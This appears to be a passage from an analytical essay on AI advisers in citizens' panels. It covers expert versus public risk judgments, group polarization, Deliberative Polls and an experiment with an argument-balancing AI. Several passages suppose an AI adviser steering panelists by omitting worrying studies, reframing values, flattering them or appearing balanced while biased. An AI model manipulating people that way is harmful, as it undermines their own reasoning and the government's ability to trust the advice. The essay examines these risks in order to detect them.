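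Flechtner applied the index to groups made up only of AI agents. In each of 1,980 runs, five language models answered the survey for one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, and in two-thirds of the runs they also deliberated for two rounds. When the agents were given detailed instructions about good deliberation, discussion raised the index by about 0.029, compared with 0.099 for people on the same topics. The agents did best on concrete local questions, such as what to do about a bridge, and their scores fell on contested topics such as begging.

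The agents' discussions scored almost as high as human ones for respect and justification. But the agents started with only about a third of the diversity of human groups, so they had little disagreement to work through. Flechtner tried to fix this in 60 further runs by giving the agents value profiles based on real participants. They then started out more diverse than human groups, but the index didn't improve. Agreement about considerations rose, while agreement about policies stayed the same. In human groups both rise, and agreement about policies rises more.

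Flechtner concludes that the agents tend to adjust their considerations to match their preferences. That doesn't quite follow, because that adjustment should have raised the index. The results seem to fit better with agents that concede points to one another but keep their rankings.

The study used models from late 2025, which newer ones have overtaken, and they were deliberating among themselves, not advising people, so it doesn't show that an assisted panel would reason badly. But it does give the government a reason not to treat agreement among several AI advisers as if it were agreement among independent people who had talked through their differences.

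### Is a change in values more suspect than a change in beliefs?

At first glance, the 3.5 points of the mosquito gap that come from beliefs look benign, because an adviser is supposed to inform people. The 2.5 points that come from weights look suspicious, because people's values are their own and an adviser shouldn't change them.

Both halves of this inference are unreliable, although it has some basis. Factual claims are usually easier to check, and a government that finds an adviser has changed citizens' values should want to know how.

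Beliefs can change for bad reasons. An adviser that mentions only the reassuring studies can lower the panel's estimate of the risk without saying anything false, and the decomposition will count this as a difference in beliefs. Members may also adopt the adviser's conclusion first and then lower their risk ratings to fit it. The decomposition would then attribute the changed conclusion to the ratings, even though they did not cause it, because it only divides up the gap and does not identify causes.

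Values can also change for good reasons. Suppose a panelist objects in principle to eliminating any animal species, and the adviser asks whether she also objects to eradicating the Guinea worm, a parasite that causes months of pain. She finds that she doesn't, and decides that her principle was too broad. She has learned no new fact about mosquitoes, but she has noticed and resolved an inconsistency in her views. The question helped her, just as it would have if a friend had asked it. It would be more worrying if the adviser raised only examples that favour release and never mentioned, for instance, species that people were glad to have spared.

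Some concepts also mix facts and values so closely that the survey can't classify them as either. Philosophers call these thick concepts. "Cruel" is a standard example, because it both describes an act and condemns it. "Damage" to an ecosystem is another. Two panelists might agree on how many mosquitoes would remain and which birds would switch to other food, and still disagree about whether the ecosystem had been damaged. Huberman's objection to artificial companions raises the same problem because it concerns what counts as connection. An adviser could change many votes by describing the release as "removing a disease carrier" instead of "altering a wild species", and it would be hard to tell whether beliefs or weights had changed.

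### What each pattern supports

If the panels have similar weights but different beliefs, the government has good reason to compare both sets of beliefs with the evidence. Independent experts can assess whether 4 or 6 is the better estimate of the risk, and whether the adviser left out studies that would have raised the assisted panel's estimate. If the assisted panel's beliefs are more accurate, better information becomes a more plausible explanation of the gap. If they are less accurate, the adviser may have steered the panel or made a mistake.

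If the panels hold the same factual beliefs but weigh values differently, better information can't be the main explanation for their disagreement. The remaining explanations are steering, noise, an argument that only one panel heard, and sound reflection by both panels that led to different conclusions. The government should ask members what changed their minds and whether they would still hold the same view after hearing the other panel's reasons, rather than expect an expert to settle the matter.

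A third possibility is that beliefs and weights don't account for the votes. Suppose both panels' answers imply support of −1, but 60% of the assisted panel approves. The survey may have missed an important consideration or measured the others badly. But assisted members may also have accepted the adviser's recommendation without adopting any reason for it. This is a realistic worry because Landes and colleagues found that a bare recommendation was about as persuasive as one with good reasons.

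The government can sometimes decide without settling the disagreement about values. Suppose independent experts put the benefit at 6 and the risk at 5. Support would then be 1 with the unassisted panel's weights and 3.5 with the assisted panel's, so both favour release. The two sets of weights lead to opposite decisions only if the benefit is more than half the risk but less than the full risk.

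## When experts and the public disagree about risk

Researchers who study how experts and the public judge risk have also had to separate facts from values. Experts know more than the public and reach different conclusions, and scholars have argued for decades about what the difference means. The disagreement between experts and the public is the best-studied precedent for the two mosquito panels.

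*The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes a comparison of public and expert concerns that the US Environmental Protection Agency made in the late 1980s. The public's five greatest health worries included radioactive waste, radiation from nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the agency's experts considered a high concern. The public worried least about indoor air pollution and radon, a natural radioactive gas that can build up in houses, while the experts ranked both as high concerns. So the experts were less worried than the public about some hazards and more worried about others.

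### How four groups rated 30 hazards

The best-known studies are by the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked three lay groups and a group of experts to judge how risky 30 activities and technologies were. The lay groups were students, members of the League of Women Voters (a US civic organisation) and members of the Active Club (a community service club). Each person ranked the hazards by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that something 20 times as risky would score 200.

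The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power first. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th. The experts also thought police work and mountain climbing were much less risky than the lay groups did, but they thought X-rays, surgery and swimming were riskier.

For 25 of the hazards, the researchers found estimates of annual deaths. The experts' average ratings matched these estimates so closely that the researchers concluded experts took risk to mean annual deaths. Lay ratings matched the estimates only moderately.

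This doesn't show that the experts were right about every hazard. Researchers can count deaths from handguns and airline crashes, but estimates for nuclear power came from models of accidents that had not happened. The experts may have agreed with those estimates partly because people with similar training produced them.

All four groups also rated the hazards on nine qualities, including how voluntary, familiar, controllable, dreaded and potentially catastrophic each risk was. The experts and the lay groups gave similar ratings, and all of them placed nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale.

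However, these qualities seemed to matter only to the lay groups' judgments of risk. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from how much people dreaded a hazard, how likely a mishap was to kill, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

In the belief-and-weight model, the experts seem to have shared the public's description of nuclear power but given dread a weight of zero. But they may just have understood the question differently. An expert who takes "risk" to mean annual deaths can rate nuclear power as low-risk and still oppose it because an accident would be catastrophic. It would have helped to ask everyone which technologies they would accept, as well as how risky they thought each one was.

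### Does the public get the facts wrong?

Sunstein thinks that when the groups disagree, the experts are usually right. His argument has roughly three premises:

1. Ordinary people make large, predictable mistakes about how many lives a hazard threatens.
2. These mistakes, more than any difference in values, explain why they fear different things from experts.
3. Experts make fewer such mistakes.

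If all three are true, policy should usually follow the experts' assessment.

Good evidence supports the first premise, much of it from Slovic's own group. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which students and League members estimated how many Americans died from each of 41 causes. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, but stroke killed about 11 times as many. They also thought accidents killed as many people as disease, but disease killed about 15 times as many.

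People tended to overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate those that kill one person at a time. This fits the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The estimates also correlated with the number of deaths reported in two newspapers, even after the researchers controlled for the true figures. Newspaper coverage may have influenced the estimates, but Slovic and colleagues point out that public concern can also influence what newspapers cover.

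Still, people usually knew which causes killed the most and the fewest. Some of their numerical errors came from how the researchers asked. The researchers told one group that 50,000 people a year died in motor vehicle accidents, and told another that 1,000 died from electrocution. Both figures were accurate, but the two groups' estimates for other causes differed by as much as a factor of five.

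Nuclear power shows why the second premise is harder to test. In *Rating the Risks*, nearly 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2 million chance of happening in any year. The difference is enormous, even considering that prompt deaths exclude later cancers and that official reviewers were later certain the study had understated its uncertainty.

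*Rating the Risks* suggests that the potential for disaster might account for much or all of the public's extra concern about nuclear power. This could support either side. Suppose one person expects an accident that kills a million people every 20 years. That averages 50,000 deaths a year, the same as motor vehicle accidents at the time, so she could rank nuclear power near the top of her list of risks even if she cared only about deaths. Another person expects an accident that kills 100,000 people once in 10,000 years, an average of ten deaths a year. If he also ranks nuclear power near the top, he must care about something else, perhaps that so many people would die at once. The first person might change her mind if she accepted the experts' estimates, but the second probably wouldn't.

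### Does the public have a richer idea of risk?

Slovic argues that the public's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out. He calls the two ways of thinking "rival rationalities" and wants each side to respect the other. His view holds only if qualities such as dread and lack of control really differ between hazards, ought to matter, and actually explain people's fears.

Sunstein accepts much of this. He calls experts who count only lives "genuinely obtuse", and thinks it is reasonable to pay special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, involve unusual suffering or fall mainly on children. Regulators can include such concerns in their calculations. In one analysis of arsenic in drinking water, the Environmental Protection Agency raised the monetary value of the risk by 7% because people had not chosen it and could not control it.

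The main dispute is whether these qualities drive people's fears. Sunstein notes that Slovic's group chose the qualities and asked people to rate them, so people didn't bring them up unprompted. Someone who already thinks a hazard kills many people may then also call it dreadful and uncontrollable. In that case, the fear would explain the ratings, not the reverse. "Dread" is especially doubtful as an explanation because it may be little more than another word for fear.

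He also finds rankings that the qualities don't seem to explain. In a longer list of 90 hazards, people put smoking 9th and marijuana 85th, although the two are about equally voluntary. The simplest explanation is that they thought smoking killed far more people. They also put pesticides 7th and X-rays 30th. A defender of Slovic could reasonably reply that patients agree to an X-ray and get the benefit themselves, whereas many people who eat pesticide residues have not knowingly agreed to the risk.

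Sunstein prefers Howard Margolis's explanation that people are often alarmed because they notice a risk but not the benefits that come with it. For example, New York parents demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts considered the danger small. The parents turned against removal when they learned that schools would have to close for weeks. Slovic's group also found that telling people about a technology's benefits lowered their estimate of its risks. This suggests that people often begin with a general feeling for or against something rather than assessing its risks and benefits separately.

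If Margolis is right about the parents, they may have overlooked a cost while their beliefs about asbestos and their values stayed the same. This doesn't quite fit the explanation that lay people misjudge deaths, or the explanation that they have a richer idea of risk. A good adviser could help by asking what the alternative would involve.

Sunstein proposes a more direct test, asking people how many deaths they expect from each hazard. If their estimates are about as good as the experts' but they still rank the hazards differently, Slovic is probably right. If their rankings follow mistaken estimates, error is the better explanation. The existing evidence supports a mixture of the two. People do make mistakes about deaths, but the League members' and students' ratings depended on dread as well as on their own estimates of deaths. Sunstein acknowledged in 2001 that nobody had worked out how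 much each explanation contributes.

### Cultural values

Members of the public also disagree with one another, as the Active Club's ranking of nuclear power shows, but both readings treat "the public" as one side of the argument. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006), a review of Sunstein's later book *Laws of Fear*, argues that the best explanation for such disagreement is cultural cognition, people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their views of how society should work. For example, someone who admires enterprise and distrusts regulation may find it easier to believe that a factory is safe.

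Some scholars infer that public fears express values even when they sound like claims of fact. If so, a government that hands decisions to experts using cost-benefit analysis would also discard people's views about what kind of society they want.

Sunstein replied that cultural cognition, when it affects factual beliefs, is largely another form of bounded rationality, the limited thinking and reliance on shortcuts that lead people into error. He agreed that officials should not neglect the public's values, but saw nothing undemocratic in ignoring its factual errors. Kahan and Slovic (2006) responded in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that cultural outlooks also pervade experts' assessments, and that it is undemocratic simply to dismiss popular perceptions as errors.

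If cultural cognition comes from relying on mental shortcuts, people who think more carefully should be less divided. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan reports that his group found the reverse. In several studies, the people who scored highest on measures of careful, effortful thinking were the most polarised about contested risks such as climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. This correlation could have other explanations. For example, careful thinkers may also follow politics more closely and know more of their own side's arguments. Kahan's group ran experiments to address this, and he says the results supported the same conclusion.

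These findings challenge Sunstein's diagnosis, but not his point about errors. Whether fracking contaminates a particular water supply is a factual question, and if two careful groups give opposite answers, at least one is wrong. A person's values may explain why she believes something false, but they don't make it true. The findings do undermine the hope that people will agree once they think harder. A sycophantic adviser could even make careful panelists disagree more.

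### How different are the experts?

Sunstein's third premise, that experts make fewer mistakes, has little direct evidence behind it. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little empirical evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and the public also differed in social and demographic ways that are related to how people see risk.

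Suppose women rate a chemical's risk at 6 out of 10 on average and men rate it at 4, whether or not they are toxicologists. If 80% of toxicologists are men and half of the public are, the toxicologists' average is 4.4 and the public's is 5. This gap comes entirely from the larger share of men among toxicologists, but it could be mistaken for an effect of their training.

In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) noted that only one earlier study, by Slovic's group, had checked the accuracy of both expert and lay judgments about the size of risks, and that it relied on 15 experts from a mixture of fields. They compared insurance underwriters with university students, and asked about the frequency of deaths instead of "risk", a word that invites people to think about dread and control. The underwriters did better on several measures,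 but only slightly. Both groups ranked the conditions well by how deadly they were, but overestimated the chance of dying from them and underestimated how much deadlier some were than others.

Expertise still has value. A lack of good studies isn't evidence that experts and the public are equally accurate, and underwriters may have no special knowledge of many causes of death. An ecologist who has studied gene drives for years probably has a larger advantage over a panelist. Experts and the public can differ greatly on technical questions. For instance, many members of the public agreed that someone exposed to a carcinogen is likely to get cancer, while most toxicologists disagreed.

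But the toxicologists also disagreed among themselves. Those in industry were far more optimistic about chemical risks than those in government or universities. Sunstein calls this affiliation bias, although the difference may also arise because cautious toxicologists avoid jobs in industry. He adds that these differences were small compared with the one between toxicologists and the public. That is a good reason to trust toxicologists on the basics, but it gives less support for relying on a single toxicologist employed by the company whose product is under review.

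Experts can also be overconfident. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges did. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the engineers' errors had been independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But the engineers were all predicting the same event, probably with similar methods, so they could all have made the same mistaken assumption.

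### Experts and the public on AI

The newest large disagreement of this kind is about AI itself. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compares Pew Research Center's survey of AI experts in the United States with its August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults. The experts were much more optimistic, as the table shows.

| View of AI | AI experts | US adults |
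|---|---|---|
| It will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about its growing use in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

All three explanations from the older debate could apply. The experts may know more about what AI can do. The public may care more about effects that are hard to count. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that about half of adults said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships. And the experts may have had a different outlook from the start, since people who are enthusiastic about a technology are more likely to make a career of it.

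Margolis's idea also fits, because a larger share of McClain and colleagues' experts than of the public expected to benefit personally from AI. The experts may notice the benefits more, or they may receive more of them. As with the toxicologists, comparing experts who work for AI companies with those who don't would be useful.

We can't tell from the survey answers which of these explanations is right. Whether AI will have a "positive" effect depends on what will happen and what a person counts as good, and excitement is even further from a factual prediction. Both the experts and the public wanted more personal control over AI and worried that the government would regulate it too little. A government that knew only how excited each group was might have expected them to disagree about regulation. The survey was done before much of the recent progress in AI, and either group may have changed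 its mind since.

### What applies to an assisted panel

In one respect, the invented mosquito panels are a better comparison than experts and the public. People choose to become toxicologists, and they may differ from everyone else before their training begins. The government drew both panels by lot from the same population, so only chance could make them differ at the start.

However, using an adviser for a few days doesn't turn panelists into experts. A toxicologist can often tell whether an animal study is good, while a panelist may only know that the adviser said it was. The reasons for trusting experts therefore apply to panelists only to the extent that the adviser is reliable. If twenty panelists repeat its estimate of the ecological risk, their agreement is little extra evidence that the estimate is right.

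The AI adviser's leanings are also harder to discover. Researchers could learn that toxicologists' views varied with their employers because they could compare many toxicologists across several kinds of employer. Anyone can ask an expert witness where she trained and who pays her, and a panel can hear from another expert who disagrees. If all 20 members use the same AI adviser, they have nothing to compare it with. The government could put the same questions to systems from several developers, much as Slovic's group surveyed toxicologists.

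Panelists may not notice what the adviser leaves out. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. For those who saw a version with several major causes missing, the share of failures attributed to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to about 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. If an adviser's list of ecological dangers omitted an important one, the mosquito panel would probably feel it had considered nearly everything, and an expert reviewing the list might too.

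In the original hazard ratings, experts agreed that nuclear power was dreadful and involuntary, but this had no apparent effect on how risky they rated it. An adviser that mostly discussed numbers of deaths could lead panelists to give these qualities little weight too, which is another effect to look for.

To check, the government could ask members of many panels whether they think a release would be irreversible. Suppose half say yes in both the assisted and unassisted panels. In the unassisted panels, 20% of those members approve of the release, compared with 60% of the rest, so overall approval is 40%. In the assisted panels, 60% of both groups approve. The whole 20-point gap would then come from members who think the release is irreversible. Those with an adviser may have heard a good reason to approve anyway, for instance that a child's death from malaria is irreversible too. Or the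 adviser may have said so much about deaths that they stopped thinking about anything else.

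## How deliberation without AI goes wrong

A panel can narrow its own thinking, just as an adviser that dwells on deaths can narrow it. The best-documented way this happens is group polarization, in which discussion tends to strengthen an initial majority, as it did in the repeated online juries. If the unassisted mosquito panel began mildly against release, polarization may account for some of its final opposition, and the assisted panel's 60% may be closer to what the arguments support.

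The term is a little confusing, because in politics polarization usually means that two camps move apart. Group polarization happens within a single group.

### Why a majority grows

Deliberation can go wrong when a group hears more arguments for the majority's view than for the minority's. This happens because people mostly know arguments for the view they already hold. Suppose there are ten good arguments for releasing the mosquitoes and ten against. Each of 20 panelists knows one argument, drawn at random from the ten on their own side, and mentions it. If 14 panelists oppose release and 6 support it, the panel will hear on average about 7.7 different arguments against release (10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁴)) and only about 4.7 in favour. A panelist who weighs everything she hears fairly will still move toward opposition, because she has heard a biased sample of the arguments.

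The other mechanism is social comparison. People care what others think of them, and once they can tell which way the group leans, some soften their disagreement or keep quiet. Others go further than the group, because they want to stand out in the direction it admires. A panelist who thinks of herself as unusually careful about nature may find that everyone else is too, and take a stronger position than the one she came with.

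The two mechanisms need different remedies. Supplying the missing arguments should help with the first, but it may not help much when someone already knows the arguments and doesn't want to be the only person making them.

Discussion can also push groups in one direction whichever side has the majority. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 members. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had favoured before talking. They attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that it is easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one. Similarly, it might be easier to argue for caution in a discussion of gene drives. If so, unassisted panels would tend to shift towards caution, and averaging over ten of them would not remove the error.

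### Like-minded groups in Colorado and Finland

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. People met in groups from their own city and discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative, so participants from the two cities ended further apart than they began.

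*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that members of each camp also became more alike, and that the shift appeared even when they gave their opinions anonymously. So they weren't just saying what the rest of the group wanted to hear. But anonymity only protects people who know they disagree, not those who have sincerely adopted the group's view in order to fit in.

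The experiment had a small sample of 63 people from two cities. The groups had no balanced briefing, discussion rules or moderators, so their discussions were closer to an argument among friends than to a citizens' assembly.

A larger experiment, held in the Turku region of Finland in 2012, gave like-minded people most of the usual features of a mini-public. The researchers surveyed a random sample about immigration and scored each person from 0 to 14, with higher scores for more permissive views. They left out people near the middle and randomly assigned the rest to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group that only answered surveys. In total, 207 people deliberated, in five restrictive groups, ten permissive groups and eleven mixed groups with four people from each side. Every group had the same briefing, a trained moderator and written rules that asked people to justify their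 opinions and respect other people's.

The restrictive groups became more permissive. Their average score rose from 5.05 to about 5.7, and reached 6.15 three weeks later. People with restrictive views moved further in the mixed groups, from 4.33 to 6.12. Permissive people didn't change in mixed groups, but became slightly more permissive when they talked among themselves, which was the only sign of polarization.

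The control group makes these results harder to interpret. Restrictive people in the control group, who never deliberated, also became more permissive, by 0.49 points compared with 0.67 in the like-minded groups, so the discussion may have added very little. Permissive people in the control group became less permissive, by 0.51 points. Compared with them, the permissive groups polarized more than the change in their own scores suggests.

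It's also odd that every significant change among the people who deliberated was toward permissiveness. The arguments for permissiveness may have been better. But some arguments against immigration are uncomfortable to make aloud in front of a moderator, which would be another rhetorical asymmetry. New facts don't seem to be the reason, since restrictive people who learned more did not change their views significantly more than those who learned less.

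Every group in Turku had rules and a moderator, so that experiment can't show whether these made a difference. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, tested this directly. They sorted people by their attitude to a linguistic minority, then randomly assigned them to like-minded discussions with or without deliberative norms. Only the groups without norms polarized. This is good evidence that the Colorado result depended on how people talked as well as on who was in each group.

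### What happened in 21 Deliberative Polls

The government drew the mosquito panels by lot, so neither is a like-minded group. A closer comparison is Luskin and colleagues' study of 21 Deliberative Polls, which included 372 small groups and 5,736 participants. Its 2,601 observations are group-issue pairs, each covering one group's attitudes to one issue before and after deliberation. Attitudes run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

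They measured three ways discussion might distort opinion. In the formulas, *s* is the standard deviation of attitudes within the group, *m* is the group's average attitude, and 1 and 2 mean before and after the discussion.

- Homogenization, in which members become more alike: *H* = *s*₁ − *s*₂.
- Polarization, in which the average moves toward the nearer extreme: *P* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × *S*, where *S* is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below.
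- Domination, in which the average moves toward the initial view of the socially advantaged members: *D* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × *R*, where *R* is 1 if those members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below.

The advantaged members are men, people with above-median education or people with above-median income, depending on the comparison.

Suppose a panel's average support for releasing the mosquitoes falls from 0.40 to 0.35, and its better-educated members started at 0.50. Then *P* is −0.05 × −1, or 0.05, so the panel has polarized. *D* is −0.05 × 1, or −0.05, so the panel has moved away from its better-educated members.

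The table shows what happened in the real groups.

| Measure | Share of pairs in which it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | 0.008 |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| Domination by those with higher incomes | 48.5% | 0.000 |

Fewer than half of the pairs polarized, and on average groups moved slightly toward the middle. If 5 members of a group of 20 each moved 0.1 toward the middle and the rest stayed put, the group's average would move by 0.025, which is more than the average in the table. Individuals did change their minds, with attitudes moving by about 0.20 on average.

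Luskin and colleagues take this as a sign that people were weighing the merits. They argue that social pressure ought to produce all three distortions most of the time, whereas there is no obvious reason why good arguments should favour the majority or the well-off. I find this only partly convincing. Social pressure that always helped the majority would show up in these figures, but a cascade that follows whoever speaks first would not. It would polarize some groups and moderate others, so the averages would be close to zero.

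The averages are also a poor guide to any one group, because 45.4% of the pairs polarized. And the definition of moderation is broad. A group that swings from mild support at 0.6 to near-total opposition at 0.1 counts as having moderated, because it moved away from the extreme it started closer to.

Luskin and colleagues credit three features of Deliberative Polls for the difference from other formats:

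1. Nobody asks participants to reach a collective decision, let alone a consensus, so they have less reason to fall in with an emerging majority.
2. Moderators discourage people from announcing which policy they support during the discussion, and there are no shows of hands. People can still say what they think a policy would do and whether that would be good.
3. Organisers sample people at random and then assign them to small groups at random, so most groups contain a range of views.

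These are plausible reasons, but the study compares Deliberative Polls only with one another, so it can't show which of the features matters. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on this and suggest experiments that vary the features. Some of them also have a stake in the answer, since Fishkin devised the method and he and Luskin have run Deliberative Polls together since the 1990s. The team has published its data, so anyone who doubts the analysis can redo it.

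A typical citizens' assembly lacks the first feature, so the reassuring figures may not apply to it.

### The case for letting some people talk among themselves

The finding on domination seems to conflict with an old complaint about deliberation. *Deliberative democracy and inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) cites evidence from juries and public hearings that people with more education and status speak more often. It also describes the worry that appeals to the common good favour whichever groups get to define it.

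Both could be right. Well-run forums may reduce these inequalities, as Karpowitz and colleagues accept. But Luskin and colleagues measure only how far a group's average moves, and a concern that nobody raises doesn't move it. Suppose two of the mosquito panelists live next to the proposed release site but don't mention it because the others seem to know more biology. The panel could have a domination score of zero and still have missed something important.

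Karpowitz and colleagues therefore defend enclave deliberation for people with little political power. Enclave deliberation is discussion among people who already share a view or a social position. It can help those with little power work out what they want and how to argue for it before they face people with more practice. The two residents might discover that they have the same objection and that it isn't stupid.

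They give the idea only "two cheers" because of its dangers. An enclave of similar people may overlook alternatives, and outsiders may not accept its conclusions. It is most likely to polarize if its members share an identity that the discussion keeps bringing up, and if they meet repeatedly without hearing other views. The paper's solution is to put the enclave in the middle of a longer process, so that its members deal with people from the wider policy debate before and after.

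Their evidence comes from a forum on city-run broadband internet, organised for people with little power over the issue. Participants gained knowledge and confidence, considered a variety of views and persuaded outside stakeholders that their deliberations were legitimate. One case shows that an enclave can avoid polarizing, but not how often. The Turku experiment provides more systematic data. *Talking with like-minded people* (Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund) uses it to study whether people who find political disagreement hard can take part more easily in like-minded groups. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) gives organisers design principles for enclaves, with examples from dialogues on racism in the United States.

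An enclave can also make a panel look as if it has polarized when it has become better informed. Suppose the unassisted panel leans against release, and the residents meet separately and come back with a clear account of what it would be like to live beside the site. If approval then falls further, the change counts as polarization on Luskin and colleagues' measure, even though it was caused by a reason the panel would otherwise have missed.

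### Signs that the unassisted panel drifted

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both mosquito panels started with average support of 0.45, and that the unassisted panel ended at 0.35 and the assisted panel at 0.55. The unassisted panel polarized by 0.10, and the assisted panel moderated by the same amount. Someone who trusts the adviser would say that the unassisted panel drifted and that the adviser kept the assisted panel from doing the same.

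The starting averages alone can't establish this, because an adviser that steered its panel toward release would produce the same four numbers. The government would need to know more about what happened in the unassisted panel.

| Record | What would suggest drift | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting average | The panel leaned against release and moved further against it | The arguments against release were better |
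| Mix of members | Few supporters of release, or many opponents with a shared identity, such as membership of one conservation group | Opponents may really be that common in the population |
| Arguments voiced | Members raised most of the arguments against release in the briefing papers and few of those in favour | Members read the papers and found the other arguments weak |
| Public votes | Waverers changed sides soon after an early show of hands, without giving a new reason | They had been persuaded earlier and hadn't said so |

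Each sign has an innocent explanation, so the signs are much more convincing together. Drift is a good explanation if a panel that leaned against release never discussed half of the case for it, took a show of hands on the first morning, and then saw four undecided members join the majority by lunch. It is a poor one if the panel heard both sides at length and members can say which argument changed their minds. Organisers would have to plan to record the discussion, because nobody can reconstruct the arguments from a vote count afterwards. Nobody recorded the sessions of the Manchester and York health juries.

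If the panel worked in small groups, the government can also check whether each group moved further in the direction it already leaned. In Colorado the liberal and conservative groups moved in opposite directions, as group polarization predicts. If groups that started for and against release all moved against it, polarization can't explain the shift. They may all have responded to the same good evidence, or to an asymmetry like the one in the mock juries. Four groups of five people would be weak evidence either way, so this check works better with many panels.

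Even clear polarization need not be a mistake. Luskin and colleagues point out that opinions can start too close to the middle as well as too far from it. One-sided media and like-minded friends push people toward the extremes, while ignorance and lack of interest keep them near neutral. If deliberation brings people closer to their full-consideration attitudes, it should moderate opinions that started too extreme and make opinions that started too neutral more extreme. Opinions on gene drives probably start too neutral, because most people have never thought about them. A panel that moved from 0.45 to 0.35 may just have started to form a view.

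*What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) also objects to treating polarization as suspicious and moderation as desirable. In the Finnish immigration experiment, the social backgrounds and the cognitive and emotional profiles of people whose views became more extreme did not differ from those of people whose views moderated. This counts against the idea that only a certain kind of person polarizes, though it doesn't show that both groups reasoned equally well.

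### An AI that supplies the missing side

If lopsided arguments cause part of the problem, an AI adviser could look for arguments that nobody has made. *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with such a system at Delft University of Technology, in which groups discussed two Dutch climate policies: compulsory energy improvements to homes and more offshore wind power.

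The researchers first grouped the answers of more than 12,000 people to a national survey into typical "personas", each with its own attitudes and reasons. During a 15-minute online discussion, the AI stepped in five times. Each time it did the following:

1. It compared the conversation with the personas and picked one whose view was missing.
2. It looked at the discussion from that persona's position to find points of disagreement.
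3. It searched a collection of documents for relevant evidence.
4. It showed the group a card describing the persona, and put forward counterarguments with the evidence.

A second AI used the same documents but summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. Each group tried both AIs, with a different policy each time.

With the argument-balancing AI, most groups' averages moved back from their initial leaning. With the common-ground AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The larger of these shifts was in a group where three of the four members started out opposed. Participants also rated the balancing AI higher for broadening the arguments (5.17 compared with 3.98) and, by a smaller margin, for reducing social pressure (4.50 compared with 3.86). These ratings fit the idea that an AI can add arguments more easily than it can make disagreement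 comfortable.

However, the experiment had only 16 participants, all master's students, in four groups. If each group were equally likely to move either way, at least three of the four would move back from their initial leaning about 31% of the time. With the common-ground AI, two of the four groups polarized, which is close to the rate in the Deliberative Polls. No group deliberated without AI, so we can't conclude from the results that the balancing AI would do better than an ordinary discussion. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive.

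The result for the common-ground AI is still a warning worth taking seriously. In the invented example where unassisted deliberation went wrong, the adviser's summaries kept the minority's arguments in view. A summary that concentrates on points of agreement might obscure those arguments and make the majority's view look like the group's.

If a balancing adviser raised approval in the assisted mosquito panel from 8 to 12, there would be a good case for calling the change a correction. A view that 10% of the public holds will be missing from a random group of four people about 66% of the time, and from a random panel of 20 about 12% of the time. An adviser that adds this view from a large survey brings the panel's discussion closer to the one a bigger sample would have had.

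It also argues against whichever side is ahead, so it doesn't seem to have a leaning in the usual sense. In a panel that began with a majority for release, it should lower approval. But it pulls groups toward the middle, and the middle isn't always right. In the earlier example of nine reassuring studies and one worrying one, an adviser that kept returning to the worrying one would leave the panel less well informed. This objection is weaker on questions of value.

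The balance also depends on which documents the researchers select and which persona the model identifies as missing, and panelists see neither choice. If the model detected missing supporters of release more readily than missing opponents, it would steer panels toward release while appearing to add balance. The government could check for this by giving the same adviser to several panels that start with a majority for release and several that start with a majority against. If the adviser raises approval in the panels that start against release but doesn't lower it in those that start in favour, either the evidence supports release or the adviser is biased toward it.

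## Whether conclusions last once the AI is withdrawn

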